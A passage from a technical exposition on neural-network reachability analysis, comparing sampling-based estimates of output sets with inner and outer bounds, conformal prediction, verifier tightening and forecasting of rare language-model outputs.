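A single run can't show that every state in a region leads to the goal, or that the system can reach every state in a region, so proving either still requires an inner set.

The tools differ widely in what they can prove and how fast. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and needed the initial set split into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only for an initial set with sides a hundredth as long. The controller's training also made a large difference. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with a controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds with one trained on whole sets of states.

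How a tool models the control loop can also change its verdict. Immrax models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and with this model it found a violation in the single pendulum problem, which the other three tools proved safe.

The controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the choice of plant and property can matter more than controller size. No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its outer bound diverged before the end of the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities.

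## Why sampled outputs understate the set

Running a network on chosen inputs gives a sample of its output set, just as CORA's simulated runs give a sample of a control loop's output set. The sampled range of an output is never wider than the true range, and the gap between them depends on how often random inputs produce outputs near the ends of the true range.

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu and colleagues measure how hard an output is to reach by sampling, using the probability that a sample lands within a distance r of it. The smallest such probability over the output set is γ(r). Reaching the least likely neighbourhood generally takes about 1/γ(r) samples.

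Sampling works well for the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has two inputs and a gentle slope. The hardest output to approach is the maximum of 2. A uniform random input from the square gives an output above 1.9 with probability 0.0256, so it takes about 39 samples on average to get within 0.1 of the maximum.

### Thin parts and steep parts

ReLU turns the leaning zonotope from the first section into a set with a thin whisker from (1, 0) to (2, 0). If we draw the multipliers of the zonotope's three generators uniformly, only one sample in 48 lands on the whisker, and one in 4,800 lands within 0.1 of its tip. The probability of landing within r of the tip is r²/48, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many samples.

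Steep parts of the network cause a similar problem. Take y = 100 · ReLU(x − 0.99) with x between 0 and 1. The output set is [0, 1], but 99 per cent of uniform inputs give 0, and the other 1 per cent produce all the other outputs. Fifty samples have about a 60 per cent chance of all giving 0. Such a sample misses only 1 per cent of the probability, but its Hausdorff error is 1, the full width of the output set.

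The sampling distribution also matters. Liu and colleagues drew starting points from a disk and stretched the disk into an ellipse. In each case, they estimated the ellipse from a million samples.

| Sampling density near the edge of the disk | Mean Hausdorff error |
|---|---|
| uniform | 0.007 |
| falls with the square of the distance to the edge | 0.061 |
| falls with the fourth power of that distance | 0.180 |

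All three distributions can produce points arbitrarily close to the edge. The last two just do so rarely.

### The mean of 784 inputs

With many inputs, sampling can understate the output set even when the function has no steep slopes or narrow peaks. Suppose a network returns the mean of 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its output set is [−1, 1], which interval propagation finds exactly. But the output is near 1 only when nearly all the inputs are near 1, which independent uniform sampling is very unlikely to produce.

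A uniform random number between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, so the mean of 784 independent ones has a standard deviation of √(1/(3 · 784)), or about 0.0206. If we sample only corners of the input box, every input is −1 or 1 and has variance 1, which raises the standard deviation of the mean to 1/28, or about 0.0357.

Both means are close to normally distributed. The largest of N draws is typically near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. For a normal variable, the probability of exceeding the average by more than z standard deviations is roughly

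e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)),

which is about 10⁻⁹ at z = 6. The largest of a billion samples should therefore be about 6 × 0.0206 = 0.12 for uniform inputs and 6 × 0.0357 = 0.21 for corners. The smallest is about as far below zero.

| Samples | z | Range from uniform inputs | Range from corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 3.09 | ±0.06 | ±0.11 |
| a million | 4.75 | ±0.10 | ±0.17 |
| a billion | 6.00 | ±0.12 | ±0.21 |
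| a trillion | 7.03 | ±0.15 | ±0.25 |
| true range | | ±1 | ±1 |

Going from a million samples to a billion widens the corner range by only 0.04 on each side. Far from the centre, the normal approximation becomes unreliable, but the probability that the mean of n random corner coordinates is at least x never exceeds e^(−n·I(x)), where

I(x) = ½(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + ½(1 − x) ln(1 − x).

*Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (2023) gives this function in a study of random corners. I(0.5) is 0.131, so reaching a mean of 0.5 takes more than 10⁴⁴ random corners. One run with every input set to 1 gives the true maximum.

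Equal weights are the worst case for a linear function. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the true maximum is the sum of the absolute weights, while the standard deviation over random corners is the square root of the sum of their squares. A billion corners therefore reach about

6 · √(w₁² + w₂² + …) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

of the maximum, as long as many inputs matter. For 784 weights drawn from a normal distribution, this is about 27 per cent. If one input matters far more than the rest, random corners soon reach nearly the whole range.

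When a network has several outputs, even the convex hull of the sampled outputs can also miss most of the output set. Suppose the network copies its n inputs, so that its output set is the input cube. As n grows, the convex hull of N random corners contains almost none of the cube's volume if N is well below 1.21ⁿ, and almost all of it if N is well above. For points sampled uniformly from the cube, the base is about 2.14 instead of 1.21, according to *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022). With 784 inputs, the thresholds are about 10⁶⁶ corners and 10²⁵⁹ uniform points.

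A hull can fill most of a cube's volume and still miss most of its corners. *Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures* (2026) proves that the hull of any set of a cube's corners contains no other corner. The cube has about 10²³⁶ corners, so the hull of 10⁶⁶ sampled corners misses nearly all of them, along with any violation that occurs only at a missed corner.

### Extremes inside the input set

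Corner samples reached further than uniform ones because a linear function always has its extremes at corners. A convex function also has its maximum at a corner, but other functions may not. The small network with a second hidden layer, used earlier to show how RsU loses points, has the output set [−3, 0]. Its outputs at the four corners of the input square are −3, −3, −1 and −1, so testing only the corners misses the top third of the range. The maximum of 0 occurs inside the square, at (0.5, 0).

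Adding some interior points can fix this, but adding more corner samples can't. The problem is smaller for tiny input sets, because few neurons are unstable over them and the network is almost linear.

### Random noise and adversarial inputs

The same effect can make a classifier look more robust than it is. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the network assign it to another class. If such a change exists, the output set crosses the boundary between two classes, but random changes of the same size or larger may never produce an output on the other side.

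Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. For each image on which a gradient-based attack could fool the classifier, they recorded the size of the smallest successful change. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size and counted the image as found if any of them changed its class. They split the three smaller data sets into two-class problems, and the figures for those data sets are medians over the problems.

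| Test images | Inputs | Attack succeeds | Found at 2× | Found at 5× | Found at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

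The last three columns show shares of the images on which the attack fooled the network. Random changes twice as large as the attack's fooled it on fewer than one in 250 of those images.

Suppose the boundary between two classes near the image is a flat plane at distance ε. Only movement perpendicular to the plane helps to cross it, and a random change in d dimensions is spread over all of them, so usually little of it is in that direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for linear classifiers, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of about √d to change the classification. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 input dimensions in which the factor is at least 15.

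The flat model overstates how often random sampling misses the boundary in real networks. With 3,072 inputs, it predicts about a 0.003 per cent chance that at least one of 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times the distance to the boundary, will cross it. But Sutton and colleagues found a crossing for 40.6 per cent of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the attack missed closer parts of the boundaries.

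The effect also depends on the distance between typical images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case where this distance shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Random changes to an image then cross the boundary with a probability that stays above a fixed positive value. Such a classifier would be easy to test, but ordinary noise would keep changing its classifications, so it would be of little use.

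### A billion corners against an inner bound

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared sampling with RsU and RsO, their inner and outer bounds, on the autoencoder from the first section, whose inputs and outputs are 784-pixel images. It has three hidden layers, which the paper lists as 30, 60 and 30 neurons in one place and 60, 30 and 60 in another. The input set allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.001. They limited each zonotope to 100 pieces per layer and the total number of zonotopes to 1,000.

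The sampling baseline ran the network on a billion randomly chosen corners of the input box. The brightness ranges it found for the output pixels were about half as wide as those from RsU, which were similar to those from RsO. The sampled images all looked very close to the reconstruction of the original digit.

RsU contains only real outputs, so the true ranges are at least as wide as its ranges. The billion samples therefore missed at least about half of the true range. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well the sampling was done or how tight the outer bound is.

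The size of the gap is not surprising. The input set is so small that each output pixel should be nearly a linear function of the input pixels. If an output pixel depended equally on about 140 input pixels, the formula for linear functions would predict that a billion sampled corners reach 6/√140, or about half, of the range. Sampling corners was sensible because a linear function has its extremes at corners.

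The experiment is weaker evidence that RsU is better than sampling in general. Kopetzki and Günnemann report no run times for this comparison, so we don't know whether the two methods used similar amounts of computation. A billion runs of this network take about 10¹⁴ multiplications, while RsU may solve up to 100 linear programs for each of as many as 1,000 zonotopes in a layer. The paper also shows the result for only one digit.

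More importantly, the baseline chose its corners without using information about the network. A stronger baseline would search for the highest and lowest value of each output pixel by following the gradient, the list of that pixel's slopes in each input. Two searches for each of the 784 pixels make 1,568 searches, and at 100 steps each they take 156,800 steps, far fewer than a billion runs. If no neuron is unstable, one gradient per pixel is enough, because the signs of the slopes identify the two corners where the pixel reaches its extremes.

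Elsewhere in the same paper, Kopetzki and Günnemann compared RsU with a search of this kind, projected gradient descent (PGD), for finding inputs that change a classifier's label. PGD repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and returns to the input set whenever a step leaves it. On input boxes with equal sides, like the one in the autoencoder experiment, the two methods performed similarly. RsU did slightly better on boxes with unequal sides, and clearly better when the input set linked the pixels. A directed search might therefore have closed much of the gap on the autoencoder, but they did not test this.

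### How many samples a given accuracy requires

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove upper and lower limits on the number of samples needed for a given Hausdorff error. They study a system that starts somewhere in a set X and follows a differential equation for a fixed time, so the output is the final state. Their result uses these quantities:

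- n is the number of dimensions of X, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume.
- L is the stretching limit. Two starting points a distance a apart end at most La apart.
- κ measures how sharp the corners of X are. At least a share κ of every small ball centred at a point of X lies inside X.
- ρ is the lowest sampling density on X, relative to uniform sampling.

For small enough r, every point of the output set lies within r of some sample with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent samples N is at least

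(1/(ρκ)) · (2LR/r)ⁿ · [ln((4LR/r)ⁿ/κ) + ln(1/δ)].

The proof covers the output set with balls of radius r/2, each centred on the output of some input. Any input within r/(2L) of that one maps into the same ball, so a sample lands in a given ball with probability at least q = ρκ(r/(2LR))ⁿ. The chance that N samples all miss a given ball is at most e^(−Nq), and summing this over all the balls gives the bracketed term in the formula. If every ball contains a sample, then every output is within r of a sample, because it is within r/2 of a centre and that centre is within r/2 of a sample.

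This argument uses only the limit on stretching, so it also works for a ReLU network with a known L. However, the resulting number of samples can be far higher than necessary. For the small network, L is 2, κ is 1/4 and R is 1.13. With r = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 109,000 samples, but 150 are enough. The formula gives a higher number because it has to work for every network with the same L, including ones with steep slopes in a small corner of the square.

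The lower limit has nearly the same form. For two or more dimensions, sufficiently sharp corners and small enough r, Liu and colleagues show that if N is below

(1/(2ρκ)) · (LR/(2r))ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)),

then every method that uses only independent samples fails on some problem in the class, with an error above r and probability greater than δ. They prove this by constructing two starting sets that differ only at a small tip. Unless a sample lands in that tip, nothing in the data can tell the two sets apart. Their July paper used two balls, each with a small hole in a different place.

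Both limits depend on the same three features of the problem.

Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2ⁿ in n dimensions, or 256 in eight dimensions. Sharp corners also make sampling less accurate because less of X surrounds them. In the plane, a triangle with a 7.5-degree tip has κ = 1/48. With 100,000 samples, its error was 1.7 times that of a disk of the same area. For an n-dimensional box, κ is 2⁻ⁿ, so the corners multiply the number of samples needed by another exponential factor.

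Stretching multiplies the number of samples needed by Lⁿ, and contraction reduces it in the same way. In one two-dimensional system whose states move closer together over time, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.03 fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 at time 2.75.

The lower limit concerns the worst case among these flows, so it doesn't show that every trained network needs so many samples. It also assumes that the method knows nothing about the problem beyond the sampled outputs. Liu and colleagues exclude methods that know both the starting set and the dynamics, and methods that use earlier results to choose new samples. A network verifier has the weights and the input set, so the theorem doesn't establish how well it can do. For the mean of 784 inputs, random sampling needs more than 10⁴⁴ corners to reach 0.5, but a method that knows the weights can find the maximum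 directly from their signs.

### Directed sampling

Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, use earlier samples to choose better ones. Their method, which they call adversarial sampling, first runs the system on random inputs and computes the centre c of the outputs. It then moves each input in the direction that most increases

(y − c)ᵀQ(y − c),

where Q is the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix. This measures the distance from the centre relative to how much the outputs already vary in each direction. If a step leaves the input set, the method moves the input back to it. The new outputs join the sample, and the process can repeat.

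The mean of 784 inputs has the same slope in every coordinate, so directed sampling moves all the coordinates of an input up together or down together. Repeated steps end at the two corners with outputs 1 and −1. Lew and Pavone also tested the method on a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to model how a simple vehicle moves. Over 100 combinations of starting set and controls, directed sampling consistently covered more of the true volume than random sampling.

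In their July paper, Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the states have 4, 6 and 8 dimensions. They fitted a power law to the error for each arm, and its exponent implies how many times more samples are needed to halve the error.

| Dimensions | Exponent, random | Samples to halve the error | Exponent, directed | Samples to halve the error | Error reduction at 3,000 samples |
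|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | 12 times | −0.354 | 7 times | 39% |
| 6 | −0.209 | 27 times | −0.270 | 13 times | 36% |
| 8 | −0.166 | 65 times | −0.222 | 23 times | 31% |

Directed sampling helped in every dimension, but both methods became less efficient as the dimension grew. According to the paper's abstract, directed sampling "improves constants but not the scaling". Its fitted exponents are steeper in all three cases, which suggests a somewhat larger benefit, but the long-run rate can't be determined from a fit over a limited range of sample sizes.

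The directed method can do slightly worse with very few samples, because it concentrates them in a few extreme directions. The October paper repeated the comparison with a simpler rule that doesn't use the simulator's gradient. This rule increased the error by 1 to 17 per cent with 2 to 100 samples, but with 3,000 samples it reduced the error by 59 per cent in 4 dimensions, 21 per cent in 6 and 13 per cent in 8.

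Gradient searches can also miss the largest output. For y = 100 · ReLU(x − 0.99), the slope is zero for every x below 0.99, so a search that starts there never moves. Like random sampling, the search finds positive outputs only if it happens to try a point above 0.99. In other networks, the search can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global maximum.

For some control systems, theory gives a way to compute extreme states instead of searching for them. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, consider systems with disturbances that can change at every moment. Random sampling works poorly for these systems because finer time steps add more random variables. Under smoothness conditions on the system and its disturbances, the paper shows how to compute a path to an extreme state from each starting direction. A second differential equation determines the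 most extreme disturbance at each moment along the path. The end points for all directions have the same convex hull as the full output set. The method still has to sample directions, but the number of dimensions to sample depends only on the system's state, not on the time step.

### Why the convex hull of a sample is neither an inner nor an outer bound

A list of sampled outputs is awkward to use in later calculations, so many methods replace it with its convex hull. If the network has one output and the input set is connected, the hull is an inner bound because the output set is an interval. Lew and Pavone point out that the hull is also an inner bound if the output set is convex.

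In other cases, the hull both contains false outputs and misses real ones. For the flattened zonotope, samples at (1.5, 0) and (5, 4.5) bring part of the notch into the hull. The hull also misses part of the true set unless another sample reaches the tip of the whisker at (1, 0).

More samples fix only one of these errors. Lew and Pavone prove that, if the sampling can reach every part of the output set, the hull of the samples converges to the hull of the output set. For the flattened zonotope, that limit still includes the filled notch, so the hull's Hausdorff error stays at about 0.70 however many samples we take. The error of the unconnected samples goes to zero.

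The false points matter only for some questions. They don't change the width of each output's range, so they don't affect the comparison of pixel ranges on the autoencoder. If the permitted set is convex, the hull extends outside it only when at least one sampled output is outside it. False alarms can occur when the permitted set isn't convex. For example, if a robot must avoid an obstacle, the hull may overlap the obstacle even though the robot never reaches it.

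The missing outputs are the more serious problem for safety. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, widen the hull by a margin ε on every side. The widened hull contains the whole output set with high probability if stretching is limited, there are enough samples near the boundary of the input set, and every boundary point of the output set comes from a boundary input. The open maps described earlier meet this last condition.

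The margin is hard to justify when there are many inputs. For the mean of 784 inputs, the argument with a margin of 0.5 works only if every boundary point, including the corner where all inputs are 1, has a sample within a distance of 7. A uniform sample is typically about 32 away from that corner.

A union of small balls around the sampled outputs can preserve a notch that the hull would fill, but it can also introduce outer error, because each ball can extend beyond the true set by up to its radius. When Liu and colleagues used balls of radius 0.05 in the stretched-disk experiment, the error under uniform sampling levelled off near 0.05.

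## What samples can guarantee

Random samples can miss most of an output set, but they support exact statements about probability. Sampling only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture and doesn't need the weights. The number of runs needed for a probability statement doesn't grow with the number of inputs the network has, unlike the number needed to reach a given Hausdorff error.

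Guarantees from samples matter most for networks too large for outer-bound methods. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. On three networks with 5 to 15 million weights, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory. A method that used about 12,000 samples took 6 to 18 minutes on average.

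### The largest of n samples

Suppose we draw n inputs independently at random and record one output for each. Let q be the value that a share R of all outputs fall below. The largest recorded output is below q only if all n are, which has probability Rⁿ. So with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of future outputs will be no larger than the largest one recorded.

For a confidence of ψ, we therefore need

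n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R.

With R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, n is 4,603. Reducing the missed share tenfold takes about ten times as many samples. The confidence level means that if we repeated the sampling many times, the largest sampled value would meet the 99.9 per cent target in at least 99 per cent of the repeats.

A range from the smallest to the largest sample can miss outputs at both ends, so it needs more samples. The sorted samples divide the distribution into n + 1 gaps, all equally likely to be large. Leaving out the first and last gaps is therefore as risky as leaving out the last two, and the confidence falls to

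1 − Rⁿ − n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹.

With 4,603 samples, this is only 94.4 per cent. A confidence of 99 per cent for both ends takes 6,636 samples.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying result in 1942. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the one-ended version to map where a network is safe. Its method, ε-ProVe, samples 3,500 inputs from a region. It labels the region safe if every output is safe and unsafe if every output is unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half and repeats the test on each half. For up to 10,000 regions, the overall confidence is 99.9 per cent that every region labelled safe contains at most 0.5 per cent unsafe inputs.

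On one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5 per cent of the input square safe in 0.4 seconds. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 per cent. These labels are useful for finding where a network needs retraining, but a region labelled safe may still contain a violation.

### Distance, distribution and adversaries

The guarantee limits how often outputs fall outside the sampled range, but not how far outside they fall. In a steeper version of the earlier example, y = 10,000 · ReLU(x − 0.9999), there is a 63 per cent chance that 4,603 uniform samples all return 0. The guarantee then holds, but the missed outputs reach 1. If the weight were a thousand times larger, the same samples would still all return 0, but the missed outputs would reach 1,000.

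The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the inputs. When the output is the mean of 784 inputs between −1 and 1, the largest output from 4,603 uniform samples is about 0.07. This exceeds 99.9 per cent of outputs when the inputs vary independently. But if all the inputs rise and fall together, as pixels do when the light changes, nearly half the outputs exceed it. An adversary who chooses the inputs can make the output 1 every time.

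### Fitting a set to the samples

A network with several outputs needs a set instead of a range. Scenario optimisation starts with a family of sets described by d adjustable numbers, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and finds the smallest one that contains all N samples. If the optimisation problem is convex, it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

according to *From Global to Local* (2026). With confidence 1 − β, the fitted set then misses at most a share ε of future outputs. A box around two outputs has four adjustable numbers, so ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01 require about 17,200 samples.

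*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) applies this approach to network outputs. A few extreme samples can make the set much larger, so a variant in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) discards some of them and accounts for their removal in the guarantee.

The convexity condition rules out many curved or notched shapes. For these, *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) considers two other ways to get a guarantee. One is to count the samples whose removal would change the fitted set, which means refitting the set without each sample in turn. The other, the simpler holdout method, is to test the fitted set on fresh samples.

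The formula becomes impractical for networks with many outputs. One of the segmentation networks, which labels street scenes, has 8.3 million outputs. A box around them has 16.6 million adjustable numbers, so the formula requires 33 billion samples. *SAVER* (2024) avoids this growth by fixing the shape of the set in advance and adjusting only how far to expand it, so d is 1.

### Conformal prediction

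Conformal prediction also reduces the problem to one number. In the basic version that Hashemi and colleagues describe, the method

- runs the network on a first batch of random inputs, and records the mean cₖ and largest deviation τₖ of each output k,
- runs it on m further inputs, and gives each result y a score equal to the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ|/τₖ over all the outputs,
- sorts the m scores and takes the ℓ-th smallest, r, and
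- returns the box in which each output k lies within τₖr of cₖ.

A new result lies in the box exactly when its score is at most r, so a guarantee for the score covers all the outputs at once. The confidence that the box contains at least a share R of future results equals the probability that fewer than ℓ of m independent scores fall in the lowest share R of the distribution. For ℓ = m, this is 1 − Rᵐ, as before. Hashemi and colleagues mostly used m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, which gives 99.7 per cent confidence that the box contains at least 99.9 per cent of future results.

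The number of outputs doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects how tight the box is, because a box can't represent how the outputs depend on each other.

A surrogate can preserve more of the output set's shape. It is a second function g that stays close to the network f and has a known output set. The method applies conformal prediction to the error f − g, then widens the surrogate's output set by the resulting error box. An earlier version used a small ReLU network as the surrogate. That network could be inaccurate, and both training it and bounding its outputs became impractical when many pixels varied.

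The September 2025 version builds its surrogate g from the original network f, without a second network. It first runs f on a batch of inputs and takes the convex hull of the outputs. For any new input, g runs f and, if the output lies outside the hull, a "clipping block" moves it to the nearest point of the hull. All of g's outputs therefore lie in the hull, and g differs from f only where f's output lies outside it.

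For the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the three sampled outputs 0.4, 1 and 1.4 give the hull [0.4, 1.4]. An output of 1.6 is clipped to 1.4, the nearest point in the hull, so its error is 0.2. If the calibration samples give an error limit of 0.3, widening the hull by 0.3 on each side gives the final set [0.1, 1.7]. This is not an outer bound, because the true set is [0, 2]. For a network with several outputs, the final set may not be an inner bound either, because both the hull and the widening can add values the network cannot produce.

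For networks with millions of outputs, the method first compresses the results to the directions in which they vary most, and the error box also covers what the compression loses. (The printed formula for the error box describes a simplex, a much smaller shape. To get a box, each multiplier must vary separately between −1 and 1.)

### How the conformal sets performed

Hashemi and colleagues first compared the two versions on a ReLU network with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, 60 hidden layers and two outputs. They used 200,000 calibration samples and allowed the set to miss up to 100 outputs in a million. Of a million new samples, 13 fell outside the plain box and 12 outside the clipped version, which fitted the samples more closely.

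This confirms the guarantee for uniform inputs. But the new samples came from the same distribution as the calibration samples, so we learn little from them about the network's extreme outputs.

For segmentation, the method labels a pixel robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label. In a test on one street image, the inputs could darken 41,471 bright pixels. The guarantee allowed a thousand in a million new samples to fall outside the final set, and about three in a million did. The sampled output ranges were together 53 per cent as wide as the set's, so the set was fairly loose compared with the range that a million samples covered.

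On a larger network for street scenes with 66 million weights, the plain box left less than 0.08 per cent of pixels undecided. Two methods based on randomized smoothing left 5 to 39 per cent undecided. Randomized smoothing labels many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and chooses each pixel's most common label.

The two kinds of guarantee differ too much for these percentages to show which method is better. Smoothing covers every image within a certain distance, including one chosen by an adversary, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed network. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network but covers only random images, here drawn uniformly, so an attack could still change the label of a "robust" pixel. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a more robust form of conformal prediction for worst-case distributions, but leave it to future work.

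### Sampled ranges inside an outer-bound method

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses samples to tighten the linear bounds of CROWN. CROWN normally relies on outer bounds on each neuron's range, which are often far too wide in later layers. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, replaces these with the smallest and largest values found by sampling.

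In the small network, both hidden neurons have the range [−2, 2]. If sampling finds only [−a, a], the two upper lines add up to x₁ + a, so the bound on y is 1 + a. With a = 1.8, this gives 2.8, which is tighter than the 3 obtained from the full range and still valid because the true maximum is 2. The bound stays valid as long as a is at least 1, because the lines are loose enough to make up for the missing part of the range. With a = 0.8, the method would return 1.8, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

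Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees. The weaker one extends the order-statistic argument to all the neurons and covers only a share R of the inputs. For 1,000 neurons, R = 0.999 and 99 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 11.5 million samples per neuron, but their main experiments used 350,000. Even the 11.5 million is somewhat low, because they use the one-ended formula for ranges with two ends.

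The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small samples, to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sample. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, the method lowers the bound by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where p is the permitted chance of error and a (here a different quantity) describes the shape of the distribution's tail, which the method estimates from the samples. It corrects the maximum in the same way. This assumes that the tail already follows its theoretical limiting shape. In the paper's own toy example, the corrected range for the output had an upper end of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89.

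The combined confidence for m neurons is 1 − 2mp. With 350,000 samples and p = 0.01, the corrections averaged 8.3 per cent of the smallest sampled value, but the combined confidence at that p falls to zero with 50 neurons. Reaching 99 per cent with 1,000 neurons requires p = 0.000005, which makes the correction at least 2,000 times larger for the same samples. Marzari and colleagues state that their later comparisons meet the 99 per cent level, but they report the size of the correction only for p = 0.01. The bounds seem unlikely to stay tight with such a small p.

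For one image and a digit classifier, an exact solver computed the ranges of all ten outputs. The bounds from α-CROWN were 39 per cent wider in total than the exact ranges. Those from α-CROWN with sampled ranges were 16 per cent wider and still contained every exact range.

PT-LiRPA also certified input changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did, averaged over ten images for each of seven networks. Marzari and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN with and without PT-LiRPA on problems from past verification competitions.

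| Benchmark | Problems | Judged safe, standard | Judged safe, sampled ranges | Time, standard | Time, sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven lighting | 72 | 69 | 71 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

The eight extra "safe" answers all concern problems that the standard verifier left undecided, so no proof confirms them. The paper describes the lost certainty as 0.01 per cent, but a confidence of 99 per cent allows a 1 per cent chance of error. The method is still useful for deciding where a longer search for a proof is likely to succeed.

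### Convex hulls from chosen directions

Another approach is to sample directions in the output space instead of inputs. For each direction, we search for the output that lies furthest that way, then take the convex hull of the outputs we find. If the output set is a disk of radius 1 and we use M evenly spaced directions, the hull is a polygon with a Hausdorff error of 1 − cos(π/M). This is 0.049 for 10 directions and 0.0005 for 100, so using ten times as many directions reduces the error about a hundredfold.

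Lew and colleagues compute such extreme states for control systems from starting directions, without a search. They prove that if every possible direction is within δ of a chosen one, the hull's error is at most a constant times δ². Widening the hull by that amount gives an outer bound on the true set. This bound is not probabilistic, but computing it requires knowing the constant, which depends on how sensitive the final state is to the starting direction.

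The proof requires smooth dynamics, so it does not strictly cover a ReLU controller. It also assumes smooth, rounded sets of disturbances and at least as many disturbances as state variables, though Lew and colleagues give approximations for boxes and for systems with fewer disturbances. The number of directions needed for a given δ grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

One test of the method used a control loop with two state variables and a neural network controller. The hull from 1,000 directions contained all 100,000 randomly disturbed runs. For the same number of samples, its error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of random sampling. ReachLP, an outer-bound method, gave sets too wide to show the loop settling down.

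### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually chooses its words at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Developers can test only a small share of the questions users will ask. Recent work therefore estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test question, and uses these estimates to predict the worst question in a much larger set.

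*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula close to the one for the largest sample. If a share F of questions have a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n independent questions exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

If one question in 1,000 exceeds τ, a set of 5,000 questions has a 99.3 per cent chance of containing at least one such question. The study tested this on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, using 30 per cent of the 7,725 prompts to estimate F and the rest as the deployment set. If paraphrases of the same question appear in both sets, predicting the risk is easier than it would be for new questions.

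We can't use this formula to estimate how high the risk goes beyond the riskiest question tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates instead. It gives each question the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the model shows the behaviour. It plots the logarithm of the share of questions above each score, fits a straight line through the ten highest-scoring questions, and extends the line to rarer questions.

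Suppose the line passes through p = 0.000001 for the riskiest question in 100 and p = 0.0001 for the riskiest in 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions divides −ln p by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. Three more tenfold steps reduce it to 2.7, so the riskiest question in a million would produce the behaviour about 6.5 per cent of the time.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested questions. Extreme value theory supports this for distributions whose extremes approach the Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits, but ten points from a small test set may not show which limit applies. The users' questions must also come from the same distribution as the test questions. If users find a new way to get around the model's safeguards, the old test questions provide no information about how often it works.

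## What a yes-or-no check leaves out and what it does better

Sampling can bound how often a network breaks a property. A yes-or-no check tests whether any input in the set breaks it, and current verifiers can often do this for networks with millions of weights. The check returns only a verdict and at most one input that breaks the property. An output set covers every margin and range at once, but computing it accurately takes much more work.

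### How a verifier reaches a verdict

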